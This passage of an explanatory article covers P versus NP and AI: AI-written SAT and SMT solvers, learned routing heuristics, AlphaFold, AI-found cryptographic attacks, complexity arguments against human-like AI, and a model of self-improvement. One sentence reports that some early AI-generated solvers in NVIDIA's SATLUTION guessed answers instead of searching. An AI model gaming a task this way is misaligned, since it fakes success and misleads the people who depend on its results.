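A gain of 13 formulas is useful, but it comes from improving clause learning and the methods around it, and it does not overcome exponential growth. By contrast, the 3-SAT algorithms in the claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis have a new growth rate but no demonstrated practical gain.

In 2026, AI agents also wrote *SMT* solvers from scratch. SMT solvers extend SAT solving to formulas about numbers or functions. Janota and Olšák (2026) report in *LLM2SMT* that an agent built one without any human-written code, and that it was competitive on standard benchmarks. Another solver, described in *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026), handles combinations of linear inequalities. It solved more instances than the winner of that category in the 2026 SMT competition, with a better overall time score. The agent needed considerable human supervision to make its code efficient, and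 its training data may have included existing solvers.

### Learned heuristics against LKH

For the TSP, the usual baseline is LKH, Helsgaun's version of Lin–Kernighan. Many papers on AI-designed heuristics compare them with weaker methods. In *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026), language models rewrote a method that repeatedly removes part of a solution and rebuilds it. The new versions beat an expert's tuned version in all 24 TSP and vehicle routing settings, but this doesn't show how they compare with LKH.

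Results measured against the optimum are less impressive. In *SimpleEvol* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano designed rules for building a tour city by city. The best rule gave tours that were on average 10.26 percent longer than the optimum on TSPLIB, a standard collection of instances. *Transferable knowledge graphs with executable learned operators for algorithm design* (2026) used the stronger GPT-5.2 with two design methods. Both produced heuristics that came within 0.03 percent of the optimum for 52 cities, but for 1,002 cities the tours were 9 and 12 percent too long. By comparison, exchanging two roads at a time gets within about 5 percent on random points. The search for heuristics was limited to 50,000 tokens, though, so a longer one might well find something better.

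Neural networks trained specifically to produce tours come much closer to LKH. The solver in *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers* (2026) uses the technique behind image generators, which gradually turns random noise into an answer. It did as well as LKH in the same time on 128 instances with 1,000 random cities, the type it was trained on. On 76 TSPLIB instances with 100 to 10,000 cities, its tours were about 1 percent worse. The cities in TSPLIB instances often follow regular patterns, as in circuit boards, unlike random points.

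An earlier comparison, *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (2025), covered both the TSP and the routing of several vehicles. With equal time limits, trained networks beat the leading classical programs in several settings, once with a limit of only 0.7 seconds. The classical programs were more reliable across different kinds of instance and when they had more time. Even with equal time limits, the hardware usually differs, because the networks run on graphics processors and LKH runs on an ordinary processor.

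Language models can also learn to write tours directly. The model in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) came close to LKH, but it was trained on good solutions that conventional heuristics had produced.

On this evidence, learned methods can match LKH on instances like those they trained on, but they haven't replaced it as the best general method. Learned methods also don't prove that a tour is the shortest.

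### Protein structure prediction

Protein structure prediction, one of AI's best-known successes, might seem to contradict NP-hardness. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a low-energy shape, which biologists want to predict from the sequence. In the simplest model of the problem, the *HP model*, each amino acid is either H (water-repelling) or P (water-attracting), and the chain lies on the points of a grid. Each pair of Hs that are next to each other on the grid, but not in the chain, lowers the energy by 1. For instance, the chain H–P–P–H has energy 0 when it is straight and −1 when it bends into a square.

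Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-complete even in this model, according to *A hybrid approach to protein folding problem integrating constraint programming*. A chain of 100 amino acids has more than 10⁶⁶ possible shapes on a three-dimensional grid. Yet AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of most natural proteins well. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom.

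AlphaFold's success doesn't contradict the NP-completeness result for protein folding, because AlphaFold solves a different problem. The result concerns finding the exact lowest-energy fold for every possible sequence on a grid, while AlphaFold predicts the shapes of real proteins and is sometimes wrong. This difference doesn't explain why AlphaFold works so well, since a problem can be difficult without being NP-hard.

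Another possible explanation is that natural proteins are easy instances. Many of them fold in less than a second, which they could not do by trying every shape. According to *Partition Function Zeros and Heat Capacity Decomposition Reveal HP Protein Foldability*, a widely accepted account is that evolved proteins have a funnel-shaped energy landscape, in which most routes downhill lead to the same structure. Short chains may be manageable in any case. *A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models* cites an estimate by Finkelstein and Badretdinov that the worst-case folding time grows roughly like e to the power n^(2/3), in nanoseconds. This gives about two seconds for 100 amino acids but something like 10²⁷ years for 1,000. (Large natural proteins usually fold in several separate parts.)

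However, a protein's structure can be hard for a computer to predict from its sequence even if the protein folds easily, and AlphaFold relies heavily on data from evolution. It compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so paired mutations indicate which parts of the chain are close together. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, note that AlphaFold's accuracy drops considerably without this information.

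They also found evidence that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function, which lets it judge fairly well how good a proposed structure is. On their account, it needs evolutionary data from related proteins for most of the search, and uses these data to find the right region among all the possible shapes.

The evidence therefore favours learning from data as the main reason for AlphaFold's accuracy. It probably also helps that natural proteins are easy cases, with stable structures to learn. AlphaFold can often predict the structures of artificial proteins from the sequence alone, and their designers choose sequences that fold into especially stable shapes. Most random sequences have no known relatives and probably no single stable shape, so AlphaFold's success with natural proteins is no reason to expect that it could solve arbitrary instances of the HP model.

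## What would follow if P equalled NP?

A proof that P = NP would mean that some algorithm solves every instance of every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which no solver or AI system of 2026 is guaranteed to do. The practical effect would depend on what else the proof showed. It might show only that a fast algorithm exists, without identifying it. It might instead give an algorithm whose running time has too large an exponent or constant to be practical, or one that is fast on real instances.

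Mathematicians have previously proved that an algorithm exists without finding it. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour showed that, for each property of graphs that survives deleting vertices and edges and merging linked vertices, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that recognises it. One such property is that the graph can be made out of string without any of its cycles forming a knot. The algorithm for this property looks for a finite list of forbidden patterns, but nobody knows the complete list, so nobody can write the program. Donald Knuth, who suspects that P = NP, said in 2014 that a proof would almost certainly be of this kind and therefore no help in practice.

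If the proof did include an algorithm, its exponent would matter a great deal. On a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, an algorithm that takes n⁶ steps would take one second for a formula with 1,000 variables, while one that takes n¹⁰ steps would take about 32,000 years. Exponents often fall after a first proof. The 2002 algorithm for recognising primes took time proportional to roughly the 12th power of the number of digits, and later versions reduced this to about the 6th. Garey and Johnson's observation that natural problems tend to have small exponents is also encouraging, but it covers only problems for which somebody has found a polynomial algorithm. Nobody has found one for any NP-complete problem in over fifty years.

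### Levin's universal search

Even if a proof that P equals NP identified no algorithm, people would already have one, because Levin described it in his 1973 paper. His *universal search* looks for an assignment that satisfies a formula by running every possible program at once, switching between them. A program L bits long gets a 2⁻ᴸ share of the computer's time. (If no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1.) Whenever a program prints something, the search checks whether it is a satisfying assignment and stops if it is. Most programs print nonsense or nothing, but this does no harm because nonsense fails the check.

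If P = NP, some program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time. It can set one variable at a time and check whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable. Suppose this program is L bits long and takes n³ steps. The universal search then finishes within about 2ᴸ × n³ steps, plus the time for checking. Since 2ᴸ is the same for every formula, this is polynomial time. So if P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiable instances, even though nobody knows which program would find the assignments.

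The constant makes the search useless, because a program of 100 bytes, or 800 bits, would take its first step only after the search had taken about 10²⁴⁰ steps. The 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimated for the observable universe would be enough to start only programs of up to 398 bits, or just under 50 bytes.

On an unsatisfiable formula, the search never stops. Anyone who knew the length of the fast program and an upper limit on its running time could work out when to stop searching and answer "no", but a proof that only shows such a program exists might not provide either number.

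### What a practical algorithm would make easy

A practical algorithm would make exact optimisation routine. In the unsolved chip-design instance with 16,928 points, the length of the shortest tour is one of the 13 whole numbers from 52,838 to 52,850. Four yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify it, starting with whether there is a tour of length 52,844 or less. The same method would optimise factory schedules, crew rosters and delivery routes.

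Some problems that don't seem to be in NP would become easy too. Suppose an engineer wants a smaller circuit that does the same job as an existing one with 100 inputs. A proposed circuit isn't obviously a certificate, because it could differ from the original on any of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of input values. But whether two circuits differ anywhere is an NP question, since a combination on which they differ is a certificate. If P = NP, a computer can answer that question quickly and so check a proposed circuit quickly. The engineer's original question then becomes an NP question. The exponents multiply, though, so if solving a problem takes the square of the time needed to check a certificate, these two rounds take the fourth power.

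Kurt Gödel saw what a fast search would mean for mathematics before anyone had defined P or NP. In March 1956 he wrote to John von Neumann, who was dying of cancer, about a machine that decides whether a logical formula has a proof of at most n symbols. He asked how fast φ(n), the number of steps the best such machine needs in the worst case, grows with n. Trying every string of n symbols takes exponential time. If φ(n) grew only like n or n², Gödel wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. People would only have to choose n large enough that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the question. Gödel considered such slow growth quite possible. No reply from von Neumann is known, and complexity theorists learned of the letter only in the 1980s.

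In modern terms, the proof is the certificate, which a program such as Lean can check. Gödel's problem is NP-complete, so he was in effect asking whether an NP-complete problem can be solved in linear or quadratic time. AI systems already find long proofs that Lean accepts, but when they fail, a proof may still exist. Gödel's machine could also show that a statement has no proof of, say, a million symbols or fewer.

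### Learning as a search for the smallest circuit

Machine learning looks for a rule that fits a set of examples and also works on new cases. We can state this as an NP question. Here are five messages, with three features of each:

| Message | a: contains a link | b: known sender | c: mentions money | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
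| 4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no |

The question is whether a circuit with at most s gates, each an "and", an "or" or a "not", gives the right answer for every message. For s = 1 the answer is "no", because every single feature, and each of the nine ways to apply one gate to different features, gets at least one message wrong. For s = 2 the answer is "yes", because "a and not b" is right for all five messages. This circuit is the certificate, and it can be checked by running it on each message.

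With 100 features and 1,000 gates, there are about 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ ways to connect the gates, many of them equivalent. Checking one of these circuits on 1.4 million messages takes 1.4 billion gate operations, which an ordinary processor can do in about a second. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical, finding a circuit that fits would also be quick.

A small circuit that fits so many examples will probably work on new ones. If a circuit is wrong about more than 1 percent of all messages, the chance that it gets 1.4 million randomly chosen messages right is below 0.99 to the power 1,400,000, or about 10⁻⁶¹¹¹. There are 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ possible circuits, so the chance that any circuit this bad fits all the data is less than 10⁻²⁰⁰. A 1,000-gate circuit that fits is therefore almost certainly right about at least 99 percent of new messages from the same source.

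If some of the labels are wrong, we can ask for a circuit that makes at most a set number of mistakes, which is still an NP question. The same approach works for short programs and for neural networks of a given size. Much of machine learning would then be a solved search problem. Today's training methods adjust a network's weights gradually, with no guarantee of finding the best ones. But the search would succeed only if a small enough circuit existed, and any guarantee of the circuit's accuracy would cover only new cases that resemble the old ones.

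### What would still be hard

Generalised chess would still need exponential time, because the proof that it does holds whether or not P = NP. For Hex and similar games, which always end after a limited number of moves, nobody knows whether P = NP would help. A winning strategy has to include a response to every possible reply, so it is usually far too long to be a certificate. P = NP would make it possible to estimate the number of solutions to an NP problem quickly, but it isn't known to make exact counting fast.

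Other problems have no algorithm, however much time is available. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Gödel's machine avoids this obstacle only because the user sets a maximum length for the proof.

A faster search can't supply missing information either. If no patient in a data set has taken a certain drug, a circuit that predicts recovery and one that predicts death may fit the data equally well. To learn which is right, researchers have to give the drug to patients and wait for the results. P = NP could help them choose the most informative experiments, but it wouldn't shorten a five-year trial.

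Some goals are also hard to turn into a test that a program can run. No program can verify that a novel is great or a constitution is fair. One could train a circuit on readers' ratings and search for the novel it rates highest, but a search that powerful would also find any text that the circuit overrates. Some early solvers from NVIDIA's SATLUTION took a similar shortcut by guessing answers instead of searching.

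### Benefits without P = NP

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thinks that people already enjoy some of the benefits P = NP would bring. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022), he imagines "Optiland", a world in which P = NP and the algorithms are practical, and argues that machine learning, better solvers and faster hardware have brought the real world part of the way there. Translation and image recognition, for example, don't require the smallest circuit that fits the data, because a large network that is usually right is good enough. He points out that this progress has left encryption intact, while a practical proof of P = NP would break most of it.

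Results on travelling salesman tours and chip verification support Fortnow's view for typical instances, but they don't show that the methods will work on every instance. He made his point about encryption before AI systems did serious research on cryptography.

### Why P ≠ NP would not make encryption safe

Breaking a code is usually an NP problem. If an eavesdropper has an encrypted message and knows part of the original, the key that connects them is a certificate. The main exception is the one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Every message of the same length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so even unlimited computing power doesn't help. Digital signatures would also be easy to forge if P = NP, provided the algorithm was fast enough. According to Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US National Institute of Standards and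 Technology (NIST), almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory if P = NP, but not necessarily in practice (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

A proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee that encryption is safe. It would show only that every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some instances, while encryption needs problems that are hard for almost every key. If an attack worked on one key in a thousand, someone who recorded a million connections with different keys could read about a thousand of them. The widely used RSA system also relies on factoring being hard. Factoring probably isn't NP-complete, so it could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

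Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system in 1978 based on the NP-complete problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. To let the intended recipient decode messages, they had to use lists with a hidden structure. Adi Shamir showed in 1982 how to exploit that structure to break the system in polynomial time, so the instances it produced were easy even though the general problem is NP-complete.

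Cryptographers therefore rely on *one-way functions*. A function f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time but no polynomial-time algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Multiplying two large random primes is the usual candidate. Multiplying 7,919 by 6,841 to get 54,173,879 takes a few lines on paper, but recovering the two factors takes much longer, and the difference grows quickly with the number of digits. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because a computer can check a proposed input in polynomial time by applying f, and if P equalled NP, it could also find one in polynomial time.

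In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in. He imagined a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting problems that Gauss can't solve but whose answers the teacher can demonstrate.

| World | What is true | How the teacher does | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | Gauss solves every problem whose answer the teacher could demonstrate | Almost none |
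| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but they are hard to find | Finding a hard problem takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their answers | Gauss fails, but the teacher doesn't know the answer either | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Gauss fails and the teacher shows him the answer | Encryption with a shared secret key, and digital signatures |
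| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | The teacher and the other pupils can exchange secrets in front of Gauss | Also secure messages between people who have never met |

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica and leave the other four worlds. Pessiland is the worst of them, because people would face hard problems everywhere and couldn't use them to keep secrets. Banks and websites rely on our world being Cryptomania. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't settle which world we live in, because they are still far from polynomial. All five worlds are defined by how difficulty grows with problem size, so even a proof that we live in Cryptomania wouldn't guarantee that a key of a particular length is safe.

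### AI systems and cryptography in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK's designers later withdrew it, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The attack showed that AI systems could find weaknesses in schemes that experts had taken seriously.

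In late November, rumours spread that AI companies were keeping much bigger results secret. On 24 November Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog comment that he had heard many rumours of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm at OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) recounts that he later crossed this out. On 25 November he wrote that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories had important unpublished results in cryptography, though he didn't know what they were. Infobae reports that he later added that he was sure only of results far short of fast factoring. Three days later an app developer claimed on X to have heard that a laboratory had cracked RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. No one has publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA. Google published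 a new factoring algorithm that week, but Aaronson described it as an important theoretical result that is no use for breaking encryption.

On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 academic and industry cryptographers. Many people took this as a sign that a major break was coming, and he had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, finds it ironic that a group meant to give measured advice made the speculation worse.

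The next day Anthropic published four papers on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems are the basis of two NIST standards, ML-KEM for encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. These standards are *post-quantum*, meaning they should withstand quantum computers, and are replacements for systems such as RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break with Shor's algorithm. Anthropic's main claim is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about highly structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, such as n to the power log n.

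According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". For keys of the size used in practice, it takes vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The group estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even for the lowest security levels, as reported by Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. That is about 10³⁰¹, compared with Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ for the observable universe. The result matters because it means longer keys would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. It has little bearing on P versus NP, because the lattice problems used in encryption are probably not NP-complete.

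Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems that use unstructured lattices. The group regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure, and some of the other results strengthen the theory behind them. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof, and its value depends on how thorough the search was. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had already called on AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

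The findings are still provisional. Martin reports that no independent mathematician had checked the proofs by 1 December and that only AI models had compared the Lean statements with the papers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten real keys.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems now in use, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* notes that the government has not said which discoveries it means, or whether they go beyond Anthropic's papers. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said that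 recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems, as quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

Experts disagree about whether AI companies should look for such attacks. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told his researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review group, argues that the search is necessary because it is better to find weaknesses before adversaries do.

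The official advice is to upgrade to post-quantum encryption faster, even though Anthropic's attack concerns the new standards. Staying with RSA would be riskier, because a far smaller quantum computer could break it. Adversaries can also store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The review group recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems whose algorithms are easy to replace. The NSA still requires ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at their highest settings, for national security systems, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. US agencies must protect key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031, and a government memo calls for the remaining systems to follow by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic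 Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

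## Is building an intelligent system itself an intractable problem?

If P equalled NP and there were a practical algorithm for NP problems, computers could quickly find the smallest circuit that fits a set of examples. Most experts think P ≠ NP, and some researchers have argued that this kind of hardness puts advanced AI out of reach. One argument is that no fast method can learn human-like behaviour from data. Another is that each improvement an AI system tries to make to itself will be exponentially harder than the last.

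### Training three units

The simplest artificial neuron is a *threshold unit*. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If some choice of weights lets a single unit classify a list of examples correctly, a computer can find one in polynomial time. Each example gives a linear inequality in the weights, so the task is a linear program.

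But a single unit can't even compute "exactly one of x and y is 1". Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t. The output for x = y = 0 must be 0, so t is above 0. The outputs for x = 1 alone and y = 1 alone must be 1, so a and b are each at least t. Then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

Three units are enough. One hidden unit outputs 1 if x + y is at least 1, and another outputs 1 if x + y is at least 2. The third outputs 1 if the first is on and the second is off.

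Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only two hidden threshold units and one output unit is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether such a network can correctly classify every example in a list, where the examples may have any number of 0-or-1 inputs. Suppose the output unit is on only when both hidden units are. Each positive example must then turn on both hidden units, and each negative example must leave at least one of them off. If we knew which hidden unit rejects each negative example, we could find the weights by linear programming. But there are 2ᵐ ways to divide m negative examples between the two units, and unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a division that works.

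In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) count this theorem among the formal obstacles that made earlier approaches to AI fragile. They also stress that it is a worst-case result. The theorem shows that good weights can exist without any reliable way to find them, but it does not show that training is hard on the data people use in practice.

### Why training works anyway

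The theorem applies to networks of a fixed size, and larger networks can be much easier to fit. With one hidden unit for each positive example, no search is needed. For the example 1, 0, 1, we choose weights 1, −1, 1 and a threshold of 2, which no other input reaches. The output unit is on if any hidden unit is. This fits every list of examples that doesn't contradict itself, in the time it takes to write down the weights. The network is useless because it outputs 0 for every input not in the examples, but it shows that the difficulty is in fitting the data with *few* units. Blum and Rivest also described a network that is NP-complete to train and a more powerful one that can be trained in polynomial time.

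Modern networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Their units respond gradually to these changes, whereas a small change in the weights of a threshold unit usually has no effect. If a network has more weights than it needs, a huge number of settings fit the data well, and training only has to reach one of them. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on 50,000 pictures with random labels. The networks learned every label even though the labels had no pattern, but what they learned could not help them label new pictures.

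Large language models usually train on more words than they have weights, so they can't memorise everything. But they don't have to fit their data exactly, because a model that predicts most of a text fairly well is still useful.

Accepting errors doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty, though. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2006 that, even when a single threshold unit can classify 99 percent of the examples correctly, finding one that gets 51 percent right is NP-hard. The data in such proofs encode another hard problem. Photographs and sentences have other kinds of structure, such as edges, repeated shapes and grammar, which networks can learn gradually. Nobody has a complete theory of why gradient descent works so well on such data.

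### The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument about human behaviour as a whole. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, she can use any present or future learning method, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. They argue that if her task is intractable, real engineers face a task at least as hard.

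They describe each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and a human response to it. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

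probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random, and ε(n) is how much better A must do. ε(n) may be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with probability δ(n), which may be just as small. For example, suppose there are 1,024 behaviours, 64 of which are suitable in each situation. Choosing at random succeeds 6.25 percent of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², a program that succeeds 6.26 percent of the time is good enough.

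The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The samples are pairs of an n-bit string x and a single bit y. We are promised that one of two cases holds, and we must tell which. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of that size is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 and γ = ½, the advantage over guessing in the second case is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling even these very different cases apart is intractable, on the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms.

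Now suppose that somebody had a polynomial-time method for Dr. Ingenia's problem. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and y as the one suitable behaviour, so that chance is ½, and set K = k.
2. Run the learning method on samples from the distribution. It returns a program.
3. Repeat this many times. If the method succeeds only once in 10,000 runs, 50,000 runs still produce at least one success with a probability above 99 percent.
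4. Test every program on fresh samples. The number of samples needed to detect an advantage of ε over guessing grows roughly like 1/ε², which is polynomial in n.
5. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance. If none exists, no program within the size limit can beat chance by a noticeable amount, so none passes the test. The procedure would therefore distinguish the two cases in polynomial time. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so the learning method can't exist.

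From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until it is tested rigorously. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because if engineers could learn the pieces and put them together in polynomial time, they would have a polynomial-time method for the whole.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The learning method in the proof has to work on whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, even one unrelated to people. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on such a distribution. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this as the central flaw. D first stands for the distribution of human behaviour and later for any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The appendix to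 the original paper requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof works, but it shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy supports this by arguing that the same proof would make tasks we know to be feasible intractable. The proof does not depend on what the situations and behaviours are, so we could replace them with the photographs and labels of ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. The proof would then show that learning to recognise those images is intractable, yet a neural network did it well in 2012. It would even apply to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which takes one addition per pixel. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability formula hard because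 satisfiability is NP-complete, when that formula might be easy because it has only two items per clause.

The idealised conditions don't support the claim either. They make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's in some respects, but having to learn from any distribution makes it harder, so the real engineer's task could still be easier than hers.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. One could try to avoid this by arguing that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results are unlearnable. For instance, if someone encrypts messages with a secret one-time pad, no learner that sees only the encrypted messages can predict the next one. But Guerzhoy replies that this doesn't make human behaviour unlearnable in any interesting sense, because the data leave out the pad. It is also unclear whether people carry out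 arbitrary algorithms or mostly ones already known and written down. A repaired proof would probably also need to account for *inductive biases*, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at some kinds of data. Image networks, for example, are built to detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture.

None of this proves that human-like behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is. His paper has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts such arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, also treats the proof as flawed. No repair seems to have been published, although some cognitive scientists still argue on similar grounds that AI systems cannot stand in for human participants in experiments.

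The formal problem also requires much less than "human-like" suggests, since a system only has to do better than chance. Language models predict the next word of human-written text far better than chance, even after thousands of words of context. van Rooij and colleagues answer that current systems fail to meet even this low standard, and cite rigorous tests in which AI systems behave differently from people. But a system can make many errors no person would make and still do better than chance.

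### Designing a mind as a search

A related conjecture treats the design of an AI system as a search through all possible programs. There are 2ᴸ programs of L bits, and finding the most intelligent one might take time exponential in L. The fact that evolution produced intelligence doesn't refute this, because evolution could have been extraordinarily lucky. In a large enough universe, intelligence would arise somewhere, and only there would anyone exist to ask how it arose. If the conjecture is right, engineers can't design a mind from scratch and would have to copy the brain.

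But engineers need only a good program, not the most intelligent one of a given length, and they don't have to search blindly. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, but training it takes only about 10²⁰ operations, because each step of gradient descent uses information about which direction reduces the error. The conjecture also seems to apply to chess programs and image recognition systems, yet people have built both.

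### Does each improvement cost more than the last?

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion". In a 2014 essay, the technologist Ramez Naam objected that building a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, for example, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before. If each new designer works only twice as fast as its predecessor, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and progress would slow.

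Evidence from other fields, collected in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), suggests that research does get harder. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The chip industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Thorstad also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponentially growing computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

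He also warns against projecting a period of fast growth into the future. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to past population figures, predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

But progress can accelerate even as research gets harder. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 or 22 times, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the last. If every doubling had also made chip researchers more than 14 percent faster, the doublings would have come faster and faster, even with no extra staff.

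### A model of self-improvement

Suppose that AI systems come in levels, that reaching each level takes twice as much research as reaching the one before, and that each level multiplies the speed of research by r. If the first step takes a year, the next takes 2/r years, the one after that (2/r)² years, and so on. This is the pattern for four values of r:

| r | Second step | Third step | Tenth step | All ten steps |
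|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 5.3 months | 9 days | 3 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 16 months | 21 months | 13 years | 50 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |

If r is above 2, progress accelerates, and the model passes through infinitely many levels in a finite time (three years for r = 3). Physical limits would stop a real system long before that. If r is exactly 2, progress is steady. If r is below 2, each step takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing but never stops.

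The threshold is 2 only because we assumed that each level takes twice as much work as the last. If each level takes c times as much, progress accelerates when r is greater than c. An exponential rise in the work required is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, provided research speed also rises exponentially and fast enough.

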